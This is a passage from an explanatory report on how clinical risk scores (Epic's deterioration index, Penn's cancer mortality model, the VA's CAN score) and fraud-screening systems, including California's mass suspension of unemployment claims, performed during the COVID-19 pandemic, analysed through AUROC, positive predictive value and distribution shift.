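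The second rule is closer to confidence-based routing, as it treats the lowest scores as safe. It would have freed about one bed in six, but five of the 50 patients it would have sent to a place with less care later deteriorated. That 10% rate was about half the 19% average for everyone still in hospital at 48 hours, but it was not small. With only 50 patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 21%. Singh told Reuter that his team did not think 90% was good enough to base a decision on, although they would have considered using the threshold if patients had far outnumbered beds.

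### Did the new disease make it worse?

The best evidence comes from a comparison at the same hospital. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* (Cummings, Ansari and colleagues, 2021) tested the index on 21,740 stays from 2019 and 607 COVID-19 stays from 2020. AUROC per stay was 0.80 in both groups, even though the share of patients who deteriorated rose from 4.2% to 20.6%. When each score was assessed separately on whether an event followed within 24 hours, AUROC was slightly higher for COVID-19 stays (0.80 against 0.76).

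The higher event rate also made its alerts look more reliable. Singh's team had first proposed a threshold of 64.8, based on 174 patients, and 80% of those who reached it deteriorated. Cummings and colleagues tried the same threshold on their 607 stays and found a positive predictive value of 58%, with a true positive rate of 45% and a false positive rate of 8%. Bayes' rule connects these figures:

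0.448 × 0.206 / (0.448 × 0.206 + 0.083 × 0.794) = 0.58

If the event rate were 35%, as it was among the first 174 patients, the same formula would give 74%, so the change in case mix explains most of the drop. At the 2019 rate of 4.2%, it would give 19%. A hospital that kept using the threshold on its ordinary patients would have received mostly false alarms, even if the model's ability to rank patients had not changed.

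Later tests elsewhere were less favourable. Byrd and colleagues studied eight Minnesota hospitals from January to May 2021, where the index ran without clinicians seeing it. Its AUROC was 0.76 for individual scores and 0.69 for whole stays. At a threshold of 68.3, almost the same as Michigan's, only 10% of high scores were followed by deterioration within 12 hours, and 8% of the scores recorded in the 12 hours before deterioration were high. These figures aren't directly comparable with Michigan's 74% and 39%, because Singh and colleagues counted each patient once and accepted an event at any later time in the stay. The Minnesota study also combined patients with and without COVID-19, so it can't show how the disease affected the index.

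The studies in Michigan and Minnesota both found that the index overstated risk when read as a probability. COVID-19 is unlikely to be the cause, because a calibrated model usually understates risk when an outcome suddenly becomes more common.

A better model was possible even without COVID-19 data. Cummings and colleagues trained a model called PICTURE on Michigan stays from 2014 to 2018. On the same 607 COVID-19 stays, its AUROC per stay was 0.90, against 0.80 for the index. In *Early Identification of Hospitalized Patients with COVID-19 at Risk of Clinical Deterioration*, Kamran, Tang and colleagues (2021) built a simpler model called M-CURES for patients who needed oxygen. They trained it on 35,040 Michigan stays from 2015 to 2019, all involving breathing trouble, and used 100 COVID-19 stays only to help choose its nine inputs. Its AUROC was 0.80 at Michigan and 0.77 to 0.84 at hospitals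 in 12 other medical centres. They compared it with the Epic index only at Michigan, so the results from the other centres don't show how the index would have performed there.

The index's measured performance has been closer to its vendor's figures than the sepsis model's was. Patel and colleagues pooled seven studies and found an average AUROC of 0.79, close to the 0.80 from Epic's own tests. Results varied, and one of the studies, on 500 COVID-19 patients, found only 0.63. Even the average is modest for a complex proprietary model. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 stays at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. The index's AUROC was 0.81, slightly below the 0.83 of the National Early Warning Score, which a nurse can work out by hand. At matched high-risk thresholds, the median warning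 time was one hour for the index and eight hours for the National Early Warning Score.

### What could have warned its users

The same-day signals would have helped little. High scores probably became more common, but so did deterioration, and a working model should give more high scores when more patients deteriorate. The index also had no way to withhold a score when a patient's disease was absent from its training records. Staff at Michigan were unlikely to complain about the index, because it sent no alerts there. If a patient deteriorated after a run of low scores, doctors would have seen another of the sudden declines they already expected from COVID-19.

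Measured accuracy was the signal that mattered. Most outcomes were known within days, but individual hospitals had too few patients to measure it precisely. If a hospital had 100 COVID-19 cases, as Parkview did, and 26 of them deteriorated, an observed AUROC of 0.79 would have a confidence interval of roughly 0.68 to 0.90, which covers both a mediocre model and a very good one. Pooling results across hospitals would have narrowed this interval quickly. Epic was in the best position to do this, and by mid-May it counted more than 16,000 COVID-19 patients at 21 organisations using the index.

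Hospitals could also have tested the index before the pandemic. Michigan had been recording its scores since late 2018, so it had the data later used to calculate the 2019 AUROC of 0.80. Published results would have given doctors a baseline and shown how many patients each threshold missed, though they would not have proved that the index worked on a new disease.

The evidence does not support calling this a failure caused by distribution shift. The true positive rate was probably low before COVID-19, and at the one hospital that compared both periods, the index ranked patients about as well during the pandemic as before. This is partly because the index predicts whether a patient will decline, not why. A patient who is breathing faster and needs more oxygen is at risk of intensive care with almost any lung disease, whereas a fever is good evidence of bacterial sepsis only when few other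 illnesses are causing fevers.

Still, hospitals that relied on the index in March 2020 were lucky that this held, because they had no published evidence that it would. Michigan was also lucky that the surge it feared never came. If it had, the hospital might have used the 37.9 threshold to choose patients for its field hospital, and about one in ten of those patients would have deteriorated.

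## Outpatient risk scores for cancer patients and veterans

A risk score for outpatients can fail without interrupting anyone, unlike Michigan's surplus sepsis alerts, which nurses noticed because each one interrupted them. In 2020, many patients stayed away from clinics and missed blood tests, which left gaps in the records used to calculate their scores. Some models treat a gap as a sign of good health, so a sick patient can drop off the clinic's high-risk list.

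Researchers later found signs that the performance of two outpatient risk scores had declined, one for cancer patients in Pennsylvania and one for veterans across the United States. The pandemic probably explains less of each decline than the published accounts suggest.

### How a missing test becomes a low score

A model needs a value for every input, so its developers must decide what to enter when a patient has none. *Machine Learning Approaches to Predict 6-Month Mortality Among Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Manz and colleagues, 2019) describes these choices for a model at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) that estimates the chance that a cancer outpatient will die within 180 days. The researchers built it from the records of 26,525 patients seen in 2016. Its 559 inputs include age, counts of diagnosis codes, and results from the 100 most common laboratory tests over the previous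 six months. They replaced a missing count with 0 and any other missing value with the median for all patients.

Either choice can make a sick patient look healthier. Only 4% of the patients died within 180 days, so a median test result is close to a typical survivor's. The model's most important input was the latest level of albumin, a blood protein that often drops in serious illness. It averaged 4.0 grams per decilitre in patients who survived and 3.7 in those who died. If a dying patient misses six months of blood tests, the model uses roughly a survivor's albumin. A patient who also misses appointments has fewer recent diagnosis codes for metastatic cancer, another important input.

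In normal times this works reasonably well, because doctors order more tests for patients they worry about, and a patient without tests is often doing fine. In spring 2020, a patient might have no tests because the clinic had cancelled them or the patient was afraid to come in. The risk of death among patients with missing tests changed, which is concept drift, and missing tests were also becoming more common.

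### The Penn cancer model

Since January 2019, Penn has used the model to prompt serious illness conversations, in which a clinician and a patient discuss the outlook and what matters most to the patient. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) describes how it worked in a 2019 trial with 14,607 patients. Every Thursday, the model scored everyone with an appointment the following week. Each clinician received a list of up to six patients with the highest scores, excluding anyone who scored below 10%, and a text message on the morning of each listed patient's visit.

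Conversations took place at 15.2% of visits by high-risk patients when clinicians had the lists and reminders, and 3.6% when they did not. A longer follow-up, *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, found a similar rise, from 3.4% to 13.5%. The share of patients who received cancer drugs near the end of life fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. By these figures, clinicians would have roughly one fewer conversation for every ten flags the model missed.

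Clinicians had little chance to notice that the model had failed to flag a patient. When Penn piloted an earlier version in 2018, it asked them whether the flagged patients were suitable for a conversation, so their feedback covered only those patients.

*Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared the model's scores across 237,336 visits in three periods.

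| | January 2019 to February 2020 | March to May 2020 | June to December 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 141,969 | 27,582 | 67,785 |
| Average predicted risk of death | 13.2% | 12% | 11.0% |
| Share flagged (risk of 10% or more) | 35.0% | n/a | 28.2% |
| No laboratory tests in the previous six months | 17.7% | 19.8% | 24.1% |
| Telemedicine visits | 0.01% | 20.0% | 26.4% |
| Died within 180 days | 7.4% | 6.3% | 6.4% |
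| True positive rate | 58.8% | n/a | 42.3% |

They used an interrupted time series, which fits one straight line to the monthly figures before an event and another to those after it:

Y = b₀ + b₁t + b₂P + b₃Pt

Here Y is the monthly figure, t is the number of months since the start, and P is 0 before the pandemic and 1 after it began. The method attributes the changes in level (b₂) and slope (b₃) to the pandemic. The researchers left out March to May 2020 to give stay-at-home orders time to take effect.

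The share of visits flagged dropped by 6.7 percentage points. It had been falling by about a quarter of a point a month before the pandemic, which the method accounts for. Afterwards it rose by 0.83 points a month, enough to reverse the drop in about eight months, and scores were returning to normal towards the end of 2020.

The fall in the true positive rate looks more serious. The model missed about four in ten of the patients who died within 180 days before the pandemic, and nearly six in ten in the later period.

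### How much the missing tests explain

The model gave nearly all untested patients the same score. Before the pandemic, their average score was 1.5%, and the middle half scored between 1.3% and 1.4%. If the score is read as a probability, it implies more than 98% confidence that the patient will live another six months, based on very little information. A clinic where staff reviewed only uncertain cases would never have reviewed these patients.

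Parikh and colleagues estimated the share of visits that should have had test results available, given the patients' age, illnesses and insurance. They expected 81.2% in the later period and found 75.9%, a shortfall of about 3,600 visits. The timing fits the model's use of tests from the previous six months. A blood test from January still counted in June, so tests missed in the spring left some records without results only in the summer and autumn.

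Still, the increase in patients with no tests accounts for less than half of the drop in predicted risk. If their share had risen from 17.7% to 24.1% and nothing else had changed, the average would have fallen from 13.2% to about 12.3%, which is 0.9 of the 2.2 points. The rest of the drop came from patients who had tests, whose average score fell from about 16% to 14%. They may have had fewer tests than usual, or they may have been healthier. Telemedicine explains little of the drop, because patients seen remotely scored only 0.9 points lower than patients seen in person.

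It is also unclear how much of the drop was an error. The 180-day death rate fell from 7.4% to 6.4%, a relative fall of 14%, while average predicted risk fell 17%. The model predicted about 1.8 times as many deaths as occurred before the pandemic and 1.7 times as many in the later period, so on average it was about as badly calibrated as before. The researchers warn that they may have missed some deaths in the later period, which would make the model look better than it was. The final journal version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), concludes that neither calibration nor overall discrimination (what AUROC measures) declined markedly.

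If most patients' scores drop together, AUROC barely changes, but the true positive rate falls because fewer patients reach the fixed 10% cut-off.

The choice of patients probably also exaggerates the fall in the true positive rate. The researchers calculated the rate only from patients who appeared in just one of the two periods. In the later period, these were mostly new patients, who had little on record at their first visit. In the earlier period, many were patients the hospital had known for years, and their "first" visit was only their first since January 2019. New patients would tend to score lower in any year. When the researchers picked a random visit for each patient instead of the first, the true positive rate was higher in both periods and fell less, from 71.5% to 59.8%. Comparing new patients in 2020 with new patients in 2019 would be a fairer test.

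The earliest signals were the share of patients without tests and the share flagged, and Penn could have calculated both every Thursday. With more than 2,000 visits a week, an alert-rate chart like the one for sepsis would probably have shown the drop by the summer of 2020. Accuracy took much longer to measure because the outcomes for June's patients were not complete until December.

There is no published report that anyone noticed the change at the time, and the first analysis appeared in March 2022. If Penn still used the trial's limit of six names in 2020, the change would have been harder to see, because a clinician whose eligible patients fell from ten to eight would still have received a full list.

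### A score that always flags one in ten

The Veterans Health Administration (VA), the largest health system in the United States, calculates a Care Assessment Needs score every week for the veterans in its primary care. A logistic regression estimates each veteran's chance of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. The VA converts these probabilities into ranks from 0 to 99, and several of its offices treat a rank of 90 or above as high risk. The VA uses the ranks to plan extra care and calculate quality statistics.

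In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, published in August 2025, Kolla, Linn and colleagues checked the score on 27.8 million observations from 7.2 million veterans. They recalculated the scores for each December from 2016 to 2020 and counted outcomes up to the following March. The VA had trained this version on 2016 data and began using it in January 2019, so the first three rows below show how it would have performed before then. The flagged shares and some of the other rates are calculated from the study's published counts.

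| Scored in December | Average predicted risk | Went into hospital or died | Share flagged | False positives, as a share of all veterans | Positive predictive value | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.7% | 3.76% | 10.0% | 8.17% | 18.3% | 48.4% |
| 2017 | 3.8% | 3.88% | 10.0% | 8.13% | 18.7% | 48.2% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 3.89% | 10.0% | 8.15% | 18.4% | 47.4% |
| 2019 | 3.9% | 3.13% | 10.0% | 8.42% | 15.7% | 50.2% |
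| 2020 | 3.7% | 2.97% | 10.0% | 8.57% | 14.3% | 48.0% |

The share of veterans flagged never changes because the cut-off is a rank. If every veteran's predicted risk doubled, the same tenth would still be flagged. Monitoring the alert rate would therefore not have revealed any change in the veterans or the model.

With the flagged share fixed, positive predictive value depends on only two things:

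positive predictive value = true positive rate × outcome rate / 0.10

For December 2018, this gives 0.474 × 0.0389 / 0.10 = 0.184. The VA flags one in ten veterans even when fewer of them go into hospital or die, so false positives replace true ones. Kolla and colleagues estimate that the last year had 18,288 more false positives than it would have had at the 2016 rate. That is an increase of only about 4%, because the score produces more than 450,000 false positives even when it works well.

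Kolla and colleagues point out that standard recalibration would not have changed which veterans the VA flagged, because the VA chose them by rank and recalibration corrects the probabilities without changing their order.

Penn's cut-off was a fixed probability, so the share of visits it flagged fell when the scores fell. If Penn had instead flagged the top 35% of visits, some of the missed patients might have stayed on the list, but Penn would have lost its clearest same-day warning, the fall in the flagged share.

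The VA's quality statistics also obscured the change. One of them, the share of high-risk veterans who have a palliative care visit, was 2.9% for 2018, 2.6% for 2019 and 2.8% for 2020. Over the same years, the share of those palliative care patients who neither went into hospital nor died within 90 days rose from 61% to 69%. Ravi Parikh, who worked on both the Penn and the VA studies, told HMP Global Learning Network that palliative care can help people who are not close to death, but that the drift undermines the purpose of the algorithm.

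### When the veterans' score got worse

Kolla and colleagues associate the drift mainly with the pandemic. They compare December 2016 with December 2018 to measure slow change before the pandemic, and December 2019 with December 2020 to measure its sudden effect. The largest change came between December 2018 and December 2019, which neither comparison covers. Positive predictive value dropped 2.7 points in that year and 1.4 points in the next.

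COVID-19 in the United States can't have affected the December 2019 scores, and it overlapped only briefly with the period over which their outcomes were measured. The study used scores from the last weekly run of the year, so the 90-day outcome window closed between March 24 and 30, 2020. At most 18 of those days came after the national emergency began on March 13.

Outcomes were 20% rarer than in the previous year's window. If they are normally spread evenly over the 90 days, a drop that large would require nearly every hospital stay and death after March 13 to disappear. A 42% reduction after that date, the size of the fall in US emergency visits that spring, would have lowered the total by only about 8%. Veterans may have begun staying home a little before March 13, but something other than staying home probably caused more than half of the drop. Kolla and colleagues say that better data,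 new diagnostic criteria and a change in case mix can all alter an outcome rate, but they don't test which of these applied.

Whatever the cause, the rarer outcome explains almost all of the fall in positive predictive value. If the score had kept its 2016 true positive rate, the formula gives a positive predictive value of 14.4% for December 2020, and the actual value was 14.3%. This is close to pure label shift, under which AUROC should remain stable, as it did. Average predicted risk stayed at 3.9% in December 2019 while the outcome rate fell to 3.13%, so the predictions implied that about 43,000 more veterans would be hospitalized or die than did.

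There is some evidence of worse ranking in the pandemic step. About 0.8 of its 1.4 points came from the outcome becoming rarer, and the other 0.6 came from a fall in the true positive rate, from 50.2% to 48.0%. The published confidence interval for that fall includes zero, but it is wider than necessary because the researchers calculated it from samples of one million veterans instead of all 5.5 million. The fall is therefore probably real, but it only returned the rate to its level from 2016 to 2018.

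Kolla and colleagues also found a marked shift in 19 of the model's inputs, including office visits, telehealth, hospital admissions, blood tests and vital signs. Most of the change came between December 2019 and December 2020, with no notable change from 2016 to 2018. Retraining the model without the shifted inputs did not reduce the drift on any measure. Kolla and colleagues still name these inputs as significant contributors to the drift, which the retraining result doesn't support.

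Missing data could also have lowered some veterans' scores. The model puts an unknown pulse in the same category as a pulse of 60 to 90 beats a minute, and does much the same for breathing rate and blood pressure. A veteran who had only video appointments for a year would therefore count as having normal vital signs. The model handles albumin and another blood test better, with a separate category for "no result". This lets it account for the risk associated with a missing test in 2016, but the reasons for missing one had changed by 2020. The overall effect seems to have been small. Average predicted risk fell only from 3.9% to 3.7% during 2020, and the median rose slightly.

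In these yearly figures, the outcome rate dropped before most of the inputs shifted. A drift detector that tested only the inputs would probably have missed the larger decline and reacted a year later to the smaller one. The VA could have seen the lower outcome rate by April 2020 by counting hospital stays and deaths, without using the model. But managers could easily have attributed the drop to the lockdown then in place, which would have been mostly wrong.

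Because the study used only one score per veteran each December, it also can't show how the score performed in April or May 2020, when veterans' use of care was presumably furthest from normal. The score could have failed badly for a few months and recovered by December.

Ranking and positive predictive value also diverged in surgery. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* tested models that predict death after an operation, which happens to about 1% of patients. In the first wave, AUROC hardly changed for one type of model, but the trade-off between predicting deaths and avoiding false alarms became much worse.

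### Separating a change in patients from a change in the data feed

The VA study recalculated its scores from stored records, which may differ from the data the software had at the time. Staff correct entries, results arrive late, and connections between computer systems fail. A model can therefore do worse in live use than in a later analysis, even if the patients have not changed.

In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021), Ötles, Oh and colleagues measured the two effects separately for a model at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model predicts which inpatients will catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea and often spreads in hospitals. The researchers ran it live on 26,864 hospital stays from July 2020 to June 2021, without showing clinicians the scores. They then extracted the same year's data again from the hospital's research database, and compared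 the model's results on both versions of the data with its results from the year before.

They measured AUROC and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). A lower Brier score is better.

| | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 to June 2020, stored data | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| July 2020 to June 2021, stored data | 0.783 | 0.186 |
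| July 2020 to June 2021, live data | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The first two rows both use stored data, so the difference between them shows the change over time. The last two cover the same patients, so the difference between them shows the effect of the data feed. AUROC fell by 0.011 overall, because the passage of time raised it by 0.005 and the live feed lowered it by 0.016. Most of the deterioration in the Brier score came from the passage of time (0.023), and only 0.003 came from the feed.

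The AUROC differences could be due to chance because only 188 patients caught the infection in the live year. The change in the Brier score is clearer but offers little information about real probabilities. Fewer than 1% of patients caught the infection, so a model that gave everyone a 0.7% risk would have had a Brier score of about 0.007. The actual Brier scores imply typical risk scores of around 0.4, partly because the researchers used each patient's highest score during the stay.

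The earlier year also includes the first wave of COVID-19, so this isn't a clean comparison of before and during the pandemic. In a separate month-by-month analysis, the model generally ranked patients better during the pandemic than before it. The researchers suggest that stricter hygiene reduced the spread of infection within the hospital. The remaining cases would mostly be patients who already carried the bacterium or had a recurrence, and these are easier to predict.

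The live feed had ordinary problems. Replacing its medication histories with the stored versions raised AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787 in the first half of the year. The feed also failed on 10 of 356 days. The live and stored scores differed by more than 0.5 for 46 stays, and 41 of those stays had many days affected by the failures. A hospital that counts missing inputs would detect both broken feeds and patients skipping tests, but staff would still have to find out which had caused the missing data.

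Some models showed little decline in performance in 2020. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals, using data up to 2017 or 2018, and tested them on records up to 2021. They found no significant change in AUROC and no surge in alerts during the pandemic, although calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis.

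Two of the German study's design choices are relevant to missing data. The researchers removed inputs that mainly showed a doctor had ordered a test used for high-risk patients, so the models relied less on whether a test had been done. They also trained the models on both complete records and deliberately incomplete ones. Both choices would probably have helped Penn's model, but the study doesn't test whether they kept its own models stable in 2020. Its patients were also in hospital, where staff could keep taking blood and measuring vital signs throughout the pandemic.

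## Fraud filters on card payments and unemployment benefits

Fraud filters often decline a payment or freeze an account before anyone has looked at the case, whereas people decided how to act on the risk scores at Penn and the VA. In 2020, honest people were spending money and claiming benefits in unfamiliar ways, and at the same time criminals were stealing on a much larger scale.

Many card-fraud models were built before the pandemic, so distribution shift could make them wrong, but most of the public evidence about them comes from the companies that sell them. The proven errors come from screening that began during the pandemic. California stopped unemployment payments on 1.1 million claims around the end of 2020, and more than half were legitimate. A federal regulator said Bank of America's automated filter wrongly rejected about 188,000 reports of theft from benefit cards.

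### How a model scores a card payment

When a customer pays by card, the shop sends the details through payment processors to the bank that issued the card. According to an article from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, the bank runs a fraud model on the details and approves or rejects the payment. Online shops often screen orders too, and can hold a suspicious one for a person to check before shipping it. This is confidence-based routing, which approves payments with low fraud scores and declines those with high scores.

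Feedzai, which sells fraud models, explained in 2020 that its models compare a card's spending in the past day or week with its average over six or eight weeks. They also use general signs of risk, such as a rapid series of payments, gambling websites, and late-night cash withdrawals. In Feedzai's example, a customer who usually spends $500 a week spends $1,000. That isn't decisive on its own, because he may have had to replace a broken dishwasher. The model raises alerts if he also makes several similar payments in quick succession, at a shop with a lot of fraud, at an hour when he is normally asleep.

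A stricter threshold catches more fraud but declines more genuine payments. One way to compare models is to measure how much fraud each catches at the same "genuine decline rate", the share of genuine payments a model declines. FICO, another vendor, uses this measure for purchases made online or by phone in *New Machine Learning Models Catch CNP Fraud Faster*. FICO reports that technology it released in 2018 caught over 30% more fraud by value at the same genuine decline rate.

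Banks learn about missed fraud when customers dispute charges, and then have to investigate each dispute. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau enforces time limits on these investigations for US debit and prepaid cards. Its *Consent Order* (2022) against Bank of America lists the limits as ten business days, 45 calendar days if the bank provisionally refunds the money, or 90 days for some payments, including debit-card purchases in shops. A customer who disputed a false March 20 charge on April 1 might not have received a final answer until June 30. A bank that waited for final answers would have had little idea in April how well its model was detecting fraud during lockdown.

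False declines are harder to count because a declined payment may never get a label showing whether it was legitimate. A customer whose card is declined may use another card or give up, and neither leads to a dispute.

Disputes also became less reliable as labels in 2020. A chargeback, in which a bank takes a payment back from the merchant, can follow a cancelled order as well as a theft. Featurespace, another fraud-software company, discussed the problem with the payment processor Worldpay and said non-fraud chargebacks had risen by up to 25%. This is a vendor's figure for the largest rise it saw. Some customers also dispute purchases they made themselves, and The Paypers' *Fraud Prevention in Ecommerce Report 2020/2021* lists this practice among the frauds of lockdown. A bank that retrained its model on every disputed charge as fraud would have mislabelled some genuine purchases as thefts.

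### When honest shoppers looked like thieves

During lockdown, people bought online for the first time or from shops they had never used. According to an interview in The Paypers' *Fraud management during challenging times*, a new customer account or sudden activity on a dormant one had been a sign of risk in fraud screening, but was now just as likely to mean a legitimate order.

Several outdated signs together do more damage than one. In an invented example, 1 in 1,000 online orders is fraudulent. Three signs (a new account, an unfamiliar shop and an unusually large order) each appear in 60% of fraudulent orders and 10% of honest ones, independently of each other. Each sign therefore multiplies the odds of fraud by 6, and an order with all three has these odds:

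1/999 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 0.216, a probability of 18%

Lockdown then raises the share of honest orders with each sign from 10% to 30%. Each sign should now multiply the odds by only 2:

1/999 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 0.008, a probability of 0.8%

The model still gives these orders an 18% chance of being fraudulent, about 22 times too high. With a single sign, the estimate would have been about three times too high. If the shop declines every order that scores above 10%, its declined orders rise from about 1,200 to about 27,000 per million, and nearly all of the extra ones are honest.

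Staff could hardly miss a change of that size in the alert rate, even without labels. A similar change may explain why Featurespace acted early. According to *New Behaviors Derail Old Training*, a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the company revamped its models because people were buying far more power tools and gardening supplies, and such surges used to trigger alerts. The summary doesn't say how many genuine payments customers lost before the revamp, or whether alerts, complaints or common sense prompted it.

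Featurespace's publicity describes the adjustment differently. In FF News' *Adaptive Behavorial Risk Models Automatically Protect Consumers*, its founder, Dave Excell, said its "self-learning" models had responded autonomously. Both accounts could be true if the software updated each customer's profile automatically while engineers changed how the model used those profiles. The company also said its product typically cuts false positives by more than 70%, but this general marketing figure doesn't measure how the models performed in 2020.

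Automatic updating has limits. Matissa Hollister of McGill University warned in May 2020 that gradual updating would not be enough after a large change, because a model needs a lot of new data to learn new rules. Hollister's *Here's how to check in on your AI system* advised companies to increase human oversight in the meantime. The advice was sound but hard for banks to follow. *Fraud-busting in the new 'normal'*, by the analyst firm Chartis Research, describes more alerts and more false positives at a time when many financial firms had fewer staff to investigate them and were working more slowly. Chartis does not measure the size of these increases.

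### Feedzai's claim that nothing broke

Feedzai disputed that the pandemic had damaged its models. Almost three months into the crisis, it reported that it hadn't changed any thresholds, that alert rates were flat, and that the models were detecting as much fraud as before. It said lockdown had mostly produced less of the behaviour the models had been trained on. Someone who suddenly bought a lot of groceries looked like other people who had always done so, and the training data included busy periods such as Black Friday.

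Feedzai's claim is plausible for purchases in shops, and a model that compares each card with its own history may well handle the change better than one with fixed lists of risky products. But Feedzai is a vendor defending its product, and the details of its claim are not quite consistent. It describes both the alert rate and the number of alerts as stable, although payments had dropped steeply, so the same number of alerts would have meant a higher alert rate.

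A flat alert rate would also be weak evidence about how much fraud the models missed. Feedzai explained that its models tend to give low fraud scores because most payments are genuine, so even a completely new type of payment would probably score low. The company acknowledged that missing fraud would be a bigger concern than false alarms, but argued that fraud has distinctive markers, such as sudden fast spending. If a new kind of fraud lacked those markers, the model would confidently approve it, no reviewer would see it, and the first sign of the error would be a disputed charge some weeks later.

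Another part of The Paypers interview describes criminals moving to digital goods such as gift cards. Delivery delays had given shops more time to review suspicious orders for physical goods, and digital purchases avoided that delay. Some thieves were also expected to keep stolen card details until lockdown ended, which would postpone the evidence further.

Vendors' figures showing a higher fraud rate don't prove that criminals were more active. Feedzai wrote that fraud stayed at the same level while payments fell, and later reported a 60% rise in the fraud rate. A constant number of frauds would produce that rise if total payments fell by 37.5%, since 1 / 0.625 = 1.6. If fraudulent and genuine payments otherwise looked the same as before, the rise would be label shift, and the models' scores would have been too low. This is the opposite of the error in the invented shop, and both errors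 could have occurred at the same bank on different types of payment.

FICO's *Open Banking* reports fraud losses on a newer type of payment, which customers make directly from a bank account through an app. From June to August 2020, one UK bank lost £7.78 to fraud for every £1,000 paid this way, compared with £0.25 per £1,000 overall. This 31-fold difference shows how much a bank's losses could depend on its mix of payment types, especially when one type was too new to have much training data. However, the figures come from a vendor and cover a single bank, and they don't show how much the pandemic added to the losses.

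None of these figures measures the false-decline rate in spring 2020. The claim that old card models wrongly blocked many honest shoppers rests on a plausible mechanism and vendors' descriptions of what they changed.

### California stops 1.1 million claims

The evidence on unemployment benefits is much better, because legislators and regulators investigated. California's Employment Development Department (EDD) runs the state's unemployment insurance. New claims regularly exceeded 400,000 a week in the spring and summer of 2020. From October they settled at about 200,000 a week, still around five times the normal level, according to *Legislative Oversight of Ongoing Challenges at EDD* (2021) by the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature on budgets.

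There was a lot of real fraud. CalMatters' *How California mistreated its working families* (2022), a commentary on a later report by the Office, puts fraudulent payments at about $20 billion, mostly from special federal programmes. The California State Auditor (2021) named the management of federal COVID-19 money a high-risk issue in August 2020, and legislators ordered an emergency audit of the department in September.

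The department then screened claims it was already paying. According to the California Senate Republican Caucus' *EDD Systemic Failure Timeline* (2024), on December 17, 2020, an algorithm flagged about a million of these claims and the department suspended them without review. The timeline is partisan, but news reports support its main facts. ABC10's *State analyst questions EDD decision to suspend 1.4 million accounts* reports that many people lost access to their benefits on New Year's Eve.

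CalMatters quotes the Office as saying that the department and an outside contractor identified the claims. The contractor was probably Thomson Reuters, since the department sent the flagged claimants to it and to the identity-checking company ID.me for verification.

The published totals differ because they cover different groups. In January 2021, Insurance Journal (2021) reported that the department had examined existing claims and found about 3.5 million potentially fraudulent. It had already disqualified nearly 2 million of these and had now suspended about 1.4 million. It asked about 1.1 million of the people with suspended claims to prove their identity. The state had processed more than 16 million claims since March, so if the department examined all of them, it flagged up to 22%.

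The table below shows the department's results as of February 18, seven weeks after New Year's Eve, as reported in Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud*. The last row and the percentages are calculated from the article's figures.

| Result by February 18, 2021 | People or claims | Share of 1.1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Verified their identity | 409,000 | 37% |
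| Never opened the email asking them to verify | 454,000 | 41% |
| Started but had not finished | 10,000 | 1% |
| Gave up or could not verify | 71,000 | 6% |
| Known or suspected fraud | 67,000 | 6% |
| Unaccounted for | about 89,000 | 8% |

More people verified later. In the end, over 600,000 workers with legitimate claims unfroze their accounts after weeks without payments, according to the Legislative Analyst’s Office (2022). At least 55% of the flags were therefore wrong, which gives this upper limit for positive predictive value:

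(1,100,000 − 600,000) / 1,100,000 = 45%

The true figure is probably below 45%. Some of the people who never replied must have been honest claimants who missed an email, struggled with the technology or had found work. Others were presumably criminals who could not verify a stolen identity. If the 67,000 known or suspected frauds were the only ones, positive predictive value would be 6%, though that is surely too low. A few criminals may also have passed the identity check, which would raise the upper limit slightly above 45%.

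The delay also affected measurement of the error rate. In mid-February, a manager could have read the table as showing that 37% of the flags were wrong, but at least 191,000 of the legitimate claimants, nearly a third, had not yet verified.

### Whether stopping the payments made sense

The positive predictive value of California's fraud flags, up to 45%, isn't low for an alert. Michigan's sepsis alerts had a value of 12% before the pandemic. But a sepsis alert prompts a nurse to check a patient, while California cut off flagged claimants' income before anyone had reviewed their claims.

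A simple cost comparison shows what the department would have had to believe. If p is the share of flags that are right, L the average loss avoided by stopping a fraudulent claim, and H the average harm from stopping a legitimate one, stopping every flagged claim is better than paying them all when:

p × L > (1 − p) × H

With p at 45%, the harm to an honest claimant has to be less than 0.82 times the loss from a fraud. The department could have met this condition, because a fraudulent claim could continue for months, while an honest claimant might eventually receive the missed payments. But back pay in March doesn't undo the harm of missing the rent in January, and a lower p makes the condition much stricter.

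The Legislative Analyst's Office objected to the mass suspension without warning and argued for a more rational approach, ABC10 reported. The department could have first asked 1,000 randomly chosen people with flagged claims to verify, while it kept paying everyone else. It could then have estimated the share of legitimate claims to within about three percentage points. Non-replies would have made the estimate less certain, but the department would still have learned that a large share of the flags were wrong before it stopped over a million payments.

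The department screened existing claims nine months into the crisis, when it already had plenty of pandemic data, so this was not a case of a working model failing because the pandemic changed its data. Some of the warning signs the screening used may have dated from before 2020, but the clearer mistake was stopping payments because of an untested flag.

The department's call centres could not have provided a useful warning. LAist, citing the Legislative Analyst's Office, reports that fewer than 1% of callers reached a staff member, so an honest claimant's complaint was unlikely to get through. Because the lines were already so full, another surge in calls would have been hard to interpret.

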